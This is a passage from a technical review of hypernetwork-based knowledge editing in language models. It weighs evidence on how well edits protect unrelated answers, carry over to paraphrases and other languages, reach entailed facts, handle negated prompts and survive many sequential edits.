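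But Meng and colleagues don't establish that this happened. According to their appendix, they trained both hypernetworks on 10,000 CounterFact records with default settings, which may have suited the new task poorly. The appendix doesn't specify the control inputs. KnowledgeEditor's edits also made the model's text much more repetitive, which suggests that the updates were too strong in general. A measure of variety in the generated text fell from 626.6 before editing to 383.0 afterwards. With MEND it fell only to 570.0, but MEND's neighbour score was even lower than KnowledgeEditor's, so general damage to the model's writing probably isn't the whole explanation.

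A lack of nearby controls could have allowed the damage, but something about training on CounterFact edits seems to have made it worse. Ordinary fine-tuning uses no control inputs at all, yet it scored 40.4 on neighbours, far above either hypernetwork trained on CounterFact. The versions trained on Wikipedia text also did better than those trained on CounterFact. The reason may be that CounterFact training rewards success on many false statements, with little penalty for changing answers about similar subjects.

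Hase and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the choice of controls matters. Using questions about the same person as controls helped in their experiment but didn't solve the problem. When they added a KL term on these questions to the training objective, alongside a paraphrase term, the share of answers that stayed the same rose by 9.71 points, but success on the edited input fell.

### Newer hypernetworks and related facts

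Some recent editing methods still use the older kind of control. *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025) trains a hypernetwork to replace a model's internal representation of an entity, and uses a KL term on unrelated inputs to protect other answers.

*PropMEND* uses questions closer to the edit. Its training data for RippleEdit, a collection of edits with questions about connected facts, include 12,223 questions on other facts about the edited subject. For example, after an edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, the model should still name Mattie Shaw as Prince's mother.

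A Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters scored 27.7% before editing on test questions about facts that should stay the same and whose answers didn't appear in the edit. Editing the model's middle-to-upper layers with MEND, trained on RippleEdit data, lowered the score to 21.6%. Using PropMEND instead raised the score to 32.0% with the same layers and to 35.4% with its preferred layers.

This is encouraging, but the test compares the edited model's answers with the correct answers instead of the unedited model's answers. A score above the unedited model's means that some wrong answers became right, but it doesn't show how many answers stayed the same. PropMEND may have improved the model's ability to answer this type of question while changing other answers.

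A second test in *PropMEND* shows that the protection depends on the editor's training data. The edits linked invented people to real places and things. For instance, after an edit stating that the fictional Elizabeth Ruiz had lived in Malaysia, the model should still name Malaysia's capital correctly.

| Editor | Familiar entities and relations | New entities, familiar relations |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 91.2% | 89.9% |
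| MEND, trained on this dataset | 58.3% | 56.6% |
| PropMEND | 93.6% | 83.0% |

PropMEND did far better than this version of MEND in both cases, but it lowered accuracy by about seven points for entities that weren't in its training data. With a larger hypernetwork and more training examples, accuracy on the new entities rose to 88.6%, close to the unedited model's score.

*Hierarchical Orthogonal Residual Spread for Precise Massive Editing in Large Language Models* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested hypernetworks on CounterFact with three models of about 6 to 7 billion parameters. After 8,000 edits, the paper's editor, HORSE, scored 53.0% to 72.7% on unrelated inputs, while MALMEN scored 38.0% to 63.6%.

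Gu and colleagues use one definition of unrelated inputs for both training and testing, so HORSE probably trained on the same kind of neighbours that CounterFact tests. They say that MALMEN's training loss also covers unrelated inputs, yet MALMEN scored about 35 points lower than HORSE on Llama 2. The score therefore seems to depend on how an editor turns its training signal into weight changes, as well as on the choice of unrelated inputs.

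## Whether an edit carries over to paraphrases

De Cao and colleagues measured equivalence accuracy, or success on paraphrases, because an editor could protect other answers very well by changing the model's response to only one exact wording. Such an edit would fail if someone asked "Which city is Namibia's capital?" instead of "What is the capital of Namibia?"

### How the test paraphrases were made

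De Cao and colleagues generated paraphrases for FEVER and for zsRE, where only about 30% of the questions have human-written ones. They translated each input from English to German and back with two machine-translation models. Beam search with a beam size of five produced 25 English candidates per input. They kept a candidate only if the unedited model gave it the same answer as the original.

This filter catches some bad translations, because a question whose meaning has changed will often get a different answer. But it also discards good paraphrases that the model happened to answer differently, and an edit is less likely to carry over to those.

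Such disagreement is common. Hase and colleagues found that an unedited BART-base model gave matching answers to 69.5% of zsRE paraphrase pairs and 25.8% of Wikidata5m pairs, so a filter of this kind would remove about three in ten zsRE pairs and three-quarters of the Wikidata5m pairs. Some of the Wikidata5m pairs should be removed because they aren't true paraphrases. Their wordings come from lists of aliases and synonyms, which contain errors such as listing the name of J.R.R. Tolkien's mother as one of his aliases.

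How far the model's answers to different wordings agree before an edit can have a large effect on scores. After edits to Wikidata5m answers, the model treated all wordings alike 90.1% of the time if its answers had fully agreed before the edit, and 77.1% of the time if they had fully disagreed. The overall figure was 84.6%, so testing only on inputs with full prior agreement would have raised it by more than five points. On zsRE, consistency rose whatever the level of agreement before the edit.

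For FEVER, the filter also makes the test stricter in one way. There are only two verdicts, so if the unedited model gave a paraphrase a different verdict from the original claim, that paraphrase already had the target verdict. Without the filter, it would have counted as a success unless the edit changed its verdict.

### Equivalence accuracy in 2021

The table gives De Cao and colleagues' results. Only the rows marked "with paraphrases" come from editors whose training objective included paraphrases.

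| Method | FEVER, generated | zsRE, generated | zsRE, human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, first layer | 42.24% | 89.86% | 93.59% |
| Fine-tuning, all layers | 95.58% | 97.77% | 98.84% |
| Fine-tuning with a weight limit, first layer | 40.30% | 72.63% | 78.21% |
| Fine-tuning with a weight limit, all layers | 83.30% | 76.41% | 79.38% |
| Hypernetwork, $L_2$ constraint | 99.01% | 97.16% | 99.24% |
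| KnowledgeEditor | 82.69% | 86.50% | 92.06% |
| KnowledgeEditor, repeated updates | 81.57% | 89.51% | 96.81% |
| KnowledgeEditor, with paraphrases | 95.25% | 91.20% | 94.53% |
| KnowledgeEditor, with paraphrases, repeated updates | 94.65% | 93.46% | 97.10% |

Without paraphrases in training, KnowledgeEditor's edits carried over to paraphrases almost twice as often as those from first-layer fine-tuning on FEVER, but slightly less often on zsRE. Part of its shortfall on zsRE comes from edits that failed outright. A single update produced the target answer 94.65% of the time. Assuming failed edits never carried over to a paraphrase, the successful ones did so about 91% of the time.

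Fine-tuning all layers beat KnowledgeEditor on paraphrases in both tasks, and the $L_2$ version did even better on FEVER. But both methods also changed many unrelated answers, so these results are weak evidence in their favor. A model that answered "Windhoek" to every question would score 100% on paraphrases of the Namibia question, so a high paraphrase score is informative only alongside a locality score. The same applies to the hypernetworks that Meng and colleagues trained on CounterFact.

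The results for KnowledgeEditor trained with paraphrases are more convincing because its retain accuracy stayed high, at 98.55% on FEVER and 98.56% on zsRE. Its success rate fell by about half a point or less on each task.

De Cao and colleagues report that paraphrase training improved equivalence accuracy by more than 70% on FEVER and more than 30% on zsRE. The accuracies themselves rose by only 12.56 and 4.70 percentage points. The percentages fit if they describe the fall in the error rate, from 17.31% to 4.75% on FEVER and from 13.50% to 8.80% on zsRE:

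$$\frac{17.31 - 4.75}{17.31} \approx 72.6\%, \qquad \frac{13.50 - 8.80}{13.50} \approx 34.8\%.$$

Every method scored higher on human paraphrases than on generated ones, which surprised De Cao and colleagues. They suggest that some automatic paraphrases aren't fluent or don't mean the same as the original. An edited model that correctly keeps its original answer to a mistranslated question would be marked wrong. Human paraphrases may also have scored higher because BART-base had trained on zsRE's human-written templates with other names filled in, whereas round-trip translation can produce wording that is new to the model.

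### What has to carry over

Because KnowledgeEditor receives only one wording of the question, any effect on other wordings has to come from the weight change itself.

MEND's formula, in which a layer's output for an input $v$ changes in proportion to $\tilde u \cdot v$, gives the simplest picture of how this can work. Suppose, unrealistically, that the first entry of a layer's input vector records which country a question is about, and the second records how the question is worded. Take three inputs:

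- $u = (1, 1)$ for the edited question,
- $v = (1, -1)$ for a paraphrase of it,
- $w = (0, 1)$ for a question about another country in the original wording.

An ordinary gradient step uses $\tilde u = u$. Since $u \cdot v = 0$ and $u \cdot w = 1$, the step leaves the answer to the paraphrase unchanged and alters the answer about the other country. If the editor instead outputs $\tilde u = (2, 0)$, its products with $u$, $v$ and $w$ are 2, 2 and 0. The answer to the edited question then changes by as much as before, the answer to the paraphrase changes by the same amount, and the answer about the other country does not change.

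Real layers don't separate meaning from wording this neatly, but training on paraphrases and control inputs favors updates of this kind. KnowledgeEditor has no $\tilde u$ to adjust, so it must get a similar effect through its mask and bias. An edit can still carry over without paraphrases in training if the model represents the two wordings similarly, which is probably why KnowledgeEditor scored above 80% when trained without them.

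In *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation*, Wan, Lao and colleagues (2026) instead attach an extra neuron to certain layers and use a diffusion model to generate its weights from each incoming query, so a paraphrase gets weights based on its own wording. Whether the edit carries over depends on whether those weights are suitable and on how the base model represents the paraphrase. They report better generality than existing editors when the number of edits is large.

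### Does training on paraphrases help?

Hase and colleagues found that it depends on the dataset. They trained their improved version of KnowledgeEditor with and without a paraphrase term in the objective:

| | zsRE: paraphrases | zsRE: random answers kept | Wikidata5m: paraphrases | Wikidata5m: random answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without paraphrase term | 94.44% | 81.96% | 64.12% | 71.04% |
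| With paraphrase term | 94.41% | 75.24% | 81.06% | 63.02% |

On zsRE, the paraphrase term didn't help and lowered retain accuracy by nearly seven points. On Wikidata5m, it raised the paraphrase score by 16.94 points but lowered retain accuracy by eight. Adding a second term that protected answers about the same person raised the share of random answers kept back to 68.42% and left the paraphrase score at 81.18%. Hase and colleagues trained one model per condition, so small differences may be noise.

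The paraphrase scores in this table count how often the edited model gives a paraphrase the same answer as the edited input, whether or not that answer is the target. This is not quite the same as equivalence accuracy. In one test with ten edits in a row, an editor installed none of its Wikidata5m targets but still scored 40.84% on paraphrases.

Even so, both groups' results suggest that paraphrase training helps most when the starting score is lower. The largest gains came on FEVER and Wikidata5m, where the starting scores were 82.69% and 64.12%. In the zsRE test by Hase and colleagues, the editor started above 94%.

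The two groups disagree about how much training on paraphrases reduces retain accuracy, which barely changed in the original KnowledgeEditor experiment. Their training objectives may explain the difference. Hase and colleagues gave every term the same fixed weight, so adding a paraphrase term increased the total weight on changing answers relative to keeping them. De Cao and colleagues used a constraint whose multiplier could rise in response to any extra divergence. Neither group tested this explanation directly.

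The choice of target also affects paraphrase scores. The improved editor scored 97.03% on zsRE paraphrases when the targets came from the model's own list of likely answers, and 94.45% when the targets were correct answers. The 2021 scores for KnowledgeEditor were measured with targets from the model's list, which are easier.

### Consistency before and after an edit

An edit can make a model's answers more consistent across paraphrases. For questions that the model had answered wrongly, Hase and colleagues measured how often its answers to different wordings agreed, both before and after an edit with their improved editor. Agreement rose from 61.39% to 94.53% on zsRE and from 24.69% to 84.56% on Wikidata5m.

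In many of these cases, the model had been giving different answers to different wordings, so there was no single stored answer to replace. The edit made the answers agree. Inconsistent answers were also no harder to change, since the correlation between consistency before the edit and success on the edited input was close to zero on both datasets.

The hypernetwork added little on zsRE, where ordinary gradient descent reached 94.44% agreement and the improved editor reached 94.71%. On Wikidata5m, the improved editor had a clear advantage, with 80.70% against 68.78% for gradient descent, though the retrained original KnowledgeEditor reached only 58.05%.

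### Rewordings on newer models

Recent benchmarks often use a language model to write the paraphrases. *WikiBigEdit* (2025) prompts a model for a question with the same content whose only accurate answer is still the given one. For example, "What is the capital of the United States?" becomes "What city serves as the capital of the United States?" This condition depends on the correct answer, whereas the 2021 filter depended on the base model's answer, correct or not.

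Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, had GPT-4 write paraphrases for QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three question-answering datasets. They edited one fact at a time and scored the results in two ways. The usual editing test supplies the correct earlier tokens of the answer as the model goes along. Their realistic test adds task instructions and lets the model write the whole answer itself, and another language model then judges it. MEND's scores were as follows:

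| Base model | Dataset | Usual test: edited wording | Usual test: paraphrase | Realistic test: edited wording | Realistic test: paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | zsRE | 96.7% | 94.9% | 28.8% | 24.4% |
| | CounterFact | 99.7% | 42.5% | 47.8% | 18.3% |
| | QAEdit | 94.2% | 90.0% | 33.3% | 32.8% |
| Mistral-7b | zsRE | 97.7% | 96.3% | 71.9% | 65.7% |
| | CounterFact | 82.0% | 35.5% | 43.1% | 14.9% |
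| | QAEdit | 90.3% | 89.5% | 54.4% | 51.6% |

MEND's paraphrase score on QAEdit with Llama 2 fell from 90.0% to 32.8% in the realistic test. Rewording caused little of this drop, since the model did almost as badly in that test on the exact question that MEND had edited. On CounterFact, however, rewording reduced MEND's score by more than half in both tests and on both models.

MEND's weakness on CounterFact paraphrases may come partly from its training data. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Robust Large Language Model Editing* reports results for MEND trained on UniEdit, the benchmark covering 25 fields of knowledge, and tested on other datasets. On Qwen3-8B, MEND scored 96.30% on zsRE paraphrases but only 45.35% on CounterFact paraphrases. Adding 512 training examples from each of three other datasets, including CounterFact, raised the CounterFact paraphrase score to 65.16%. The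 score on unrelated inputs also rose, from 83.54% to 89.59%, so the gain didn't come from edits that changed more unrelated outputs.

The paper's own hypernetwork, IBKE, compresses the gradient information into a small intermediate representation before computing the update. With the same extra examples, its score on CounterFact paraphrases rose from 55.03% to 84.26%. All these scores are lenient, since a target token counts as correct if it is among the model's five most probable tokens. By this measure, even the unedited Qwen3-8B scored 38.03% on zsRE paraphrases. The improvement from a few hundred examples is still good evidence that a hypernetwork learns a kind of transfer suited to its training edits.

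On newer models, too, paraphrase scores can hide edits that spread too far. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, used EVOKE, a benchmark of 1,489 false edits. If an edit makes Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft, EVOKE asks who established Microsoft, who founded Amazon and when Microsoft was founded. The new answer is right only for the first question. The table gives the rate at which each model favoured it:

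| Base model | Editor | Paraphrase | Same relation, other subject | Same subject, other relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | none | 8.49% | 10.44% | 2.18% |
| | MEND | 77.55% | 60.12% | 25.98% |
| | ROME | 99.22% | 15.50% | 57.42% |
| Mistral-7B | none | 15.86% | 16.16% | 2.40% |
| | MEND | 67.46% | 50.03% | 24.02% |
| | ROME | 95.10% | 19.39% | 50.87% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | none | 12.95% | 13.79% | 6.33% |
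| | MEND | 90.20% | 84.36% | 51.31% |
| | ROME | 98.64% | 18.35% | 67.25% |

MEND's 90.20% on Qwen3.5-9B is weak evidence of paraphrase consistency, because the next column shows that the edit reached questions about other subjects almost as often as it reached paraphrases. MEND seems to have tied the new answer largely to the type of question. ROME tied it to the subject instead, so its edits rarely spread to other companies but often produced the new answer to other questions about Microsoft.

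### Text before the question

A paraphrase test normally presents the question alone, but in a conversation other text comes first. Park, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested whether an earlier sentence could bring back the old answer in *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*. They started from CounterFact edits, such as one that changes Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to soccer, and used Wikidata to find words linked to the subject, the old answer or the new one. They then had GPT-4o mini write a sentence of at most 20 words using each chosen word. One example mentions FIBA, the international basketball federation.

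The edits used MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads each fact over several layers. Without a preceding sentence, 90.9% of the edits succeeded. A preceding sentence with a rare word linked to the old answer cut this to 72.7%, while one with a common word cut it only to 88.0%. The same sentence lowered the success rate more when it came from the user than when it appeared as the model's own earlier reply.

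MEMIT computes its updates with varied text before the edited statement, but that text starts from common words such as "The" or "Because" and has little to do with the fact. Park and colleagues improved on MEMIT by using the subject, the old answer and the new answer in the preceding text, and by penalising differences between the resulting internal representations. A hypernetwork could train on similar text, because KnowledgeEditor's objective doesn't require the paraphrase set to contain bare questions.

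Plain task instructions can also make an edit less reliable. In a test on Llama-3-8b, Yang and colleagues added instructions before the question about the edited fact and kept the rest of the usual scoring. ROME's success rate fell from 98.5% to 93.0% and MEMIT's from 96.5% to 90.7%. GRACE, which keeps corrections in an external memory, fell from 99.8% to 41.2%.

### Other languages

Translation is a more demanding kind of rewording because both the question and the answer change form. *Edit Once, Update Everywhere* (2025) extends the usual definition of the task to other languages. After an edit in one language, the model should give the translated target answer to the translated question and its paraphrases, and keep its old answers to translated control questions.

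Edits often fail to carry over to another language. In *CLM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese and English, edits in the two languages behaved almost independently. When a model was edited to give one new answer in Chinese and a different one in English, it gave each answer in the corresponding language. The two updates pointed in nearly perpendicular directions, so an edit in one language contributed almost nothing to the change needed in the other.

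*On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) separates two reasons an edit may fail to carry over to another language, in editors that, like ROME, treat a layer as a memory to rewrite. The edit may barely affect the model's representation of the question in the other language, or it may push that representation in the wrong direction. In MEND's terms, the first corresponds to a small $\tilde u \cdot v$ and the second to an unsuitable $\tilde\delta$. The second problem persisted across languages and layers, even with the best layer chosen for each fact. Aligning the model's representations of different languages helped edits spread but didn't consistently make them succeed.

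These results leave open whether a hypernetwork could do better. Its paraphrase set could include translations, but the training loss would then have to use the answer in each translation's language. A single MEND update to a layer also might not work for both languages, because each token's $\tilde\delta$ fixes one direction of change and the two languages may need different ones.

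## Whether an edit reaches what follows from the fact

A paraphrase asks for the same answer in other words, but changing a fact should also change the answers to some other questions. One CounterFact edit, which Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, use as their example, changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. Three kinds of prompt test different things about the edited model:

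- a reworded question, such as "What was Danielle Darrieux's first language?", which should get the answer "English"
- a follow-on question, such as "In which country did Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue originate?", which should now get "England" instead of "France"
- a negated statement, "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not", which the model should complete with something other than "English".

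A loss on paraphrases trains only for the reworded question, because it uses the same target, "English", for every input. The follow-on question has a different answer, and the model needs a second fact to find it. If that question were in the control set, the constraint would even favour keeping "France". The loss also doesn't discourage the model from completing the negated statement with "English". An editor could do well on paraphrases by making "English" more likely whenever the input mentions both Darrieux and languages.

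### Entailed claims in 2021

Hase and colleagues used the LeapOfThought dataset to test how edits affect implied claims. It pairs each fact with a claim whose truth or falsity follows from it. For example, if a viper is a vertebrate, then a viper has a brain. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base to classify such statements as true or false, edited the model to correct facts it had misclassified as false, and checked how it then classified the paired claims.

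The model judged the claim correctly after 74.48% of edits with KnowledgeEditor, 75.50% with the improved version and 72.48% with ordinary gradient descent. Each figure has a margin of error of more than four points, so these differences are too small to tell the methods apart. Before editing, the model judged 93.66% of the facts correctly, which left only about 280 test facts to correct.

The edits did help, since the model had judged only 58.30% of these claims correctly beforehand. But some of the gain may not involve inference, because every edit changed a verdict from false to true. An edit that also pushed other statements about vipers towards "true" would have fixed any true claims the model had rejected.

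Adding a training term for entailed claims didn't improve the score, which was 76.43% without the term and 71.87% with it, a difference within the margin of error. This was a weak test, because the entailed claim follows only when the fact is true, so the term applied only to edits from false to true. These made up less than 10% of the training data. Hase and colleagues showed the editor these edits more often to compensate, but that added no new examples.

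The model's own reasoning also limits an edit, which can hardly spread from a fact to a claim that follows from it if the model doesn't connect the two. Before any editing, the model judged 85.63% of such claims correctly when it had judged the fact correctly. When it got a claim wrong, it rejected the fact as well, as consistency requires, only 16.51% of the time.

Hase and colleagues also tested whether changes carry through a chain, using an ordinary optimiser to make the edits. In cases where changing verdict A changed verdict B, and changing B changed verdict C, changing A also changed C 66.64% of the time on FEVER and 24.38% on LeapOfThought. They would expect 100% from a logically consistent model, unless some other belief also affected C.

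### Training on questions that need the new fact

*PropMEND*, published in June 2025, puts follow-on questions into the training loss of a MEND-style editor. Suppose the new fact is that Keir Starmer has become prime minister of the UK. One training question asks in what year the prime minister of the UK was born, and its answer, 1962, doesn't appear in the fact. With $P$ such questions $q_i$ and their answers $a_i$, the edit loss is

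$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{edit}} = -\frac{1}{P} \sum_{i=1}^{P} \log p(a_i \mid q_i, \theta').$$

Each follow-on question has its own answer, unlike in the paraphrase loss. The hypernetwork still receives only the gradient from the new fact, so it has to learn weight changes that let the model combine this fact with others. No follow-on questions are needed to make an edit.

PropMEND changes two other parts of MEND. It computes the fine-tuning gradient from every token of the fact, written as ordinary text, instead of only from the answer to a question. It also edits the upper 12 of the 16 layers in Llama 3.2 1B, whereas MEND usually edits three layers.

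The first test used RippleEdit, with 3,686 edits for training and 500 for testing. GPT-4o mini graded the answers. In 31.9% of the test questions, a correct answer already appears in the text of the edit, so a model can succeed by copying it. The table therefore separates these from the other questions whose answers should reflect the edit:

| Method | Answer appears in the edit | Answer doesn't appear |
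|---|---|---|
| No edit | 11.6% | 9.2% |
| Further training of all weights on the fact | 76.0% | 7.8% |
| MEMIT | 17.0% | 12.7% |
| MEND, trained on zsRE | 64.5% | 8.2% |
| MEND, trained on RippleEdit | 63.5% | 8.2% |
| PropMEND | 75.7% | 22.4% |
| Fact placed in the prompt, no edit | 36.7% | 22.4% |

MEND gave the new answer in most cases where copying was enough, but did slightly worse than the unedited model on questions that needed more than copying. On those questions, PropMEND more than doubled the unedited model's score and matched the result of putting the fact in the prompt.

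A score of 22.4% is still low, but this may be partly because the base model lacks the related facts. Many RippleEdit questions involve obscure people and places. If the base model can't name Keir Starmer's siblings, even a successful edit making him prime minister won't let it name the prime minister's siblings.

### New entities and new relations

The test with invented people and companies uses a second dataset, Controlled RippleEdit, which covers 189 real entities and 38 relations that language models generally know. In one text, Adam Jacobson was born in the U.S., spent most of his adult life in South Korea and later lived in China. A follow-on question is about the currency of the country where he was born.

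The developers trained PropMEND on 4,000 of these texts and used it to edit Qwen 2.5 1.5B. They then tested it on familiar entities and relations, and on ones that the training data had left out:

| Method | Both familiar | New entities | New relations | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 8.0% | 6.8% | 10.5% | 9.1% |
| MEND, usual settings | 12.3% | 9.9% | 11.1% | 10.9% |
| MEMIT | 16.0% | 16.1% | 13.9% | 9.6% |
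| PropMEND | 64.0% | 34.7% | 33.3% | 17.7% |
| PropMEND, scaled up | 98.5% | 42.2% | 42.9% | 17.8% |
| Fact placed in the prompt, no edit | 63.1% | 59.4% | 58.6% | 51.9% |

"New entities" here means real places, people and things that were absent from training, such as Portugal.

PropMEND beat the other editors in every column, but its lead was smaller on questions less like its training data. The scaled-up version was trained on 30,000 texts and had a hypernetwork of 3.4 billion parameters, more than twice the size of the model it edited. It answered nearly every familiar question correctly, but did no better than the smaller version when both the entity and the relation were new.

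One possible explanation is that the editor learns to store likely answers in advance. Its training covered only about 30 relations, so when given a text about someone born in the U.S., it could link that person directly to the dollar, Washington and the other expected answers. It would then do well on familiar relations without teaching the model to combine facts. The unedited model could combine facts when the text was in its prompt, since its score stayed above 50% in every column. The developers didn't test this explanation, and PropMEND's gains on new relations suggest that it also learned something more general.

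The training questions mattered. When the developers replaced them with paraphrases in a version that edited only five layers, the score on familiar entities and relations fell from 56.7% to 10.6%, close to the unedited model's 8.0%. This is the most direct evidence that training on paraphrases doesn't teach an editor to handle follow-on questions. Two other changes to this version lowered the score less. Computing the gradient only from answer tokens reduced it to 42.5%, and editing the top five layers instead of the five below them reduced it to 41.2%.

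These results are limited evidence about corrections. Controlled RippleEdit adds facts about people and companies that don't exist, so the model has no old answer to replace. An edit to Darrieux's mother tongue, by contrast, has to override "French" and whatever the model has linked to it. The developers also tested only single edits and short answers, and in preliminary tests PropMEND tended to make longer answers worse.

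Other work avoids relying on the weights to combine facts. *EchoEdit*, by Shi, Huang and colleagues, builds a graph of the facts that an edit may affect. A separate planner then splits a complex question into simpler ones, which the model answers using the graph.

### Supplying facts with a larger hypernetwork

Dhankhar and colleagues studied how the ability to supply facts grows with the size of the hypernetwork and the model. In their July 2026 experiments, a transformer, the kind of network that most language models use, reads a small set of facts as text and averages its internal representations into one vector. From this vector it predicts two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, for every weight matrix in the upper half of the target model's layers. With the settings they used, the change is

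$$\Delta W = 0.02\,BA,$$

which has rank 4 at most. The entries of $A$ and $B$ all lie between $-1$ and 1, so no single weight can change by more than 0.08.

The hypernetwork is trained on MegaWikiQA, a new dataset built by following links between facts in Wikidata5m. One question asks for the birthplace of the head of government of Marie Curie's country of citizenship, which takes three facts to answer. Questions need between one and four facts, and the final training set has 1.25 million examples. In most experiments the hypernetwork receives one relevant fact and three random facts as distractors, so for a question that needs three facts, the model must supply the other two itself.

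Dhankhar and colleagues fitted the loss on the answers to a power law, $\mathcal{L} = a x^b$, where $x$ is the quantity they varied. A more negative exponent $b$ means that the loss falls faster as $x$ grows. They also fine-tuned models of different sizes for comparison:

| What grows | Familiar domains | New domains | New domains, reworded | New domains, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernetwork width | −0.096 | −0.100 | −0.036 | −0.075 |
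| Hypernetwork depth | −0.088 | −0.096 | −0.042 | −0.063 |
| Facts per example | −0.080 | −0.077 | −0.028 | −0.077 |
| Target model, with hypernetwork | −0.226 | −0.184 | −0.107 | −0.171 |
| Target model, LoRA fine-tuning | −0.250 | −0.151 | −0.083 | −0.119 |
| Target model, full fine-tuning | −0.249 | −0.183 | −0.069 | −0.101 |

Doubling the size of the target model lowers the hypernetwork's loss in familiar domains by about 14%, since $2^{-0.226} \approx 0.855$. Doubling the hypernetwork's width lowers it by about 6%. Dhankhar and colleagues conclude that extra computing power is better used on the target model. But a larger target model needs a larger hypernetwork to predict its weight changes. In this experiment the hypernetwork grew from 310 million to 2.8 billion parameters, so the effects of the two models' sizes are hard to separate.

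The researchers held out philosophy, linguistics and civil engineering to test the methods on unseen entities and relations. On reworded questions from these domains, doubling the size of the target model lowered the loss by about 7% with the hypernetwork, 6% with LoRA and 5% with full fine-tuning. They see this as evidence that hypernetworks generalise better as models grow.

The evidence is weaker than it looks. Each exponent for the target model comes from only four or five model sizes, and a steeper curve doesn't mean a lower loss at any given size. The base model was also about 4.8% more accurate in the held-out domains than in the others, so those domains weren't entirely new to it. The paper is also unclear about whether the collection of facts was available during testing. One passage rules out any access to it, but another describes weight changes based on facts supplied at that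 stage. Without the relevant fact, a correct answer would depend largely on what the model had already learned.

Supplying a fact is also a different task from overwriting one. The facts in MegaWikiQA come from Wikidata, and the model may already know many of them. Strengthening a true answer doesn't show that a hypernetwork can replace a stored answer with a different one, or update everything that depended on the old answer.

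### Negated prompts

Liu and colleagues argue that edits often work through shortcuts, where the model links a name to a new answer regardless of the rest of the sentence. They tested nine editors, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, all of which first locate the weights to change. They didn't test any hypernetworks, though they name KnowledgeEditor, MEND and RLEdit. They say hypernetworks need compute-intensive retraining for each new fact, which isn't true of KnowledgeEditor or MEND.

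For each dataset, they made 2,000 edits in batches of 100. Some edits used plain statements, such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English", and others used the same statements with "not". They then asked the model to complete both plain and negated prompts. The table gives the range across the nine editors on Llama 3 8B, counting how often the model produced the target answer exactly:

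| Dataset | Plain edit, plain prompt | Plain edit, negated prompt | Negated edit, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 95.6–98.4% | 66.9–76.7% | 75.6–86.4% |
| zsRE | 93.6–96.4% | 83.0–88.6% | 81.9–91.9% |
| MQuAKE | 77.9–96.7% | 52.4–64.9% | 67.3–81.8% |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 65.1–78.3% | 4.2–8.2% | 34.2–55.8% |

A model that took account of "not" should score low in the last two columns. On the first three datasets, the edited model usually gave the target answer anyway. For example, a model with these CounterFact scores would usually name English as Darrieux's mother tongue after an edit stating that it is *not* English.

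Wiki-Counterfact is a clear exception to what Liu and colleagues describe as a complete collapse on all four datasets. With MEMIT, the model gave the target for 77.5% of plain prompts on that dataset but only 6.2% of negated ones. The exception also holds for Qwen2.5 7B, which gave the target for at most 14.8% of negated prompts.

Liu and colleagues also don't report how the unedited models completed negated prompts, which would be an important comparison. If the original model often wrote that Darrieux's mother tongue "is not French", "is not English" after the edit would be the same mistake with a new answer. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) suggests this is likely. It found that unedited models often answer negated prompts badly even though they register the negation, because attention in their middle and late layers promotes the answer to the positive version of the prompt.

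*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) pairs each question with a negated version and counts how often the model gives the original answer to both, to study interventions on the model's internal representations. The same count before an edit would be an easy baseline to measure, and comparing it with the count after the edit would show how much of the failure comes from editing.

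The design of these nine editors is another reason to expect trouble with negation. They aim to change what the model computes at the last token of the subject, here "Darrieux". Llama and Qwen process text from left to right, so at that point they haven't processed "is" or "is not". The edited layer therefore makes the same change at "Darrieux" for both prompts, and only later processing can distinguish them. This supports the claim that the edit depends little on the rest of the sentence.

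In a second test in the same paper, which avoids negation, Liu and colleagues turned each edit into a statement and asked the model whether it was true or false. On Llama 3, the nine editors scored 46.1% to 76.5% on CounterFact, even though the same models completed at least 95.6% of the plain prompts with the target. On Qwen2.5, they scored 27.0% to 37.3%. This test is better evidence of a gap between producing an answer and treating it as true, because the score leaves out statements that the model called true both before and after editing.

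Neither test isolates the effect of a single edit, because the model had already received 2,000 edits. The results are good evidence that editors in this family can have high success rates and still fail seriously. They are weaker evidence that the edits work only by shortcut, because damage from the other edits and the original model's handling of negation could both have contributed to the failures.

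A hypernetwork's performance is harder to predict. MEND transforms the gradient for every token, including those after the subject, so its updates could in principle respond to "not". But its usual training loss doesn't reward this, and Ye and colleagues found that its edits often spread to questions about other subjects. Adding negated prompts to the training data, with a penalty for giving the target answer, would directly test whether a hypernetwork can learn to distinguish them from ordinary prompts.

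Standard evaluations still don't check whether an edit reaches what follows from the fact. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (November 2026) uses only the three usual measures, which are success, generality and locality. An editor could do well on all three and still leave the model unable to tell "is" from "is not".

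## Many edits in a row, and tests closer to real use

In most early tests of KnowledgeEditor and MEND, researchers made one edit, tested the model, and restored the original weights before making the next edit. With 10,000 test questions, this produces 10,000 separate models with one change each. Someone maintaining a model in real use would have to keep earlier corrections while making new ones. Hase and colleagues expected developers to make many corrections over long periods, so they also tested models after ten edits in a row.

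### Why earlier edits make later ones harder

KnowledgeEditor and MEND learn only from edits to the original weights. Both use the fine-tuning gradient, which depends on the current weights, so each edit changes the gradients used for later edits. MEND also rescales its inputs using the mean and standard deviation from training. If a gradient entry had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.01 during training, and earlier edits push it to 0.05, MEND's network receives a 5, a value that almost never occurred in training. The network may then produce a poor update, which moves the weights further from the originals and makes the next gradient even less like those in training.

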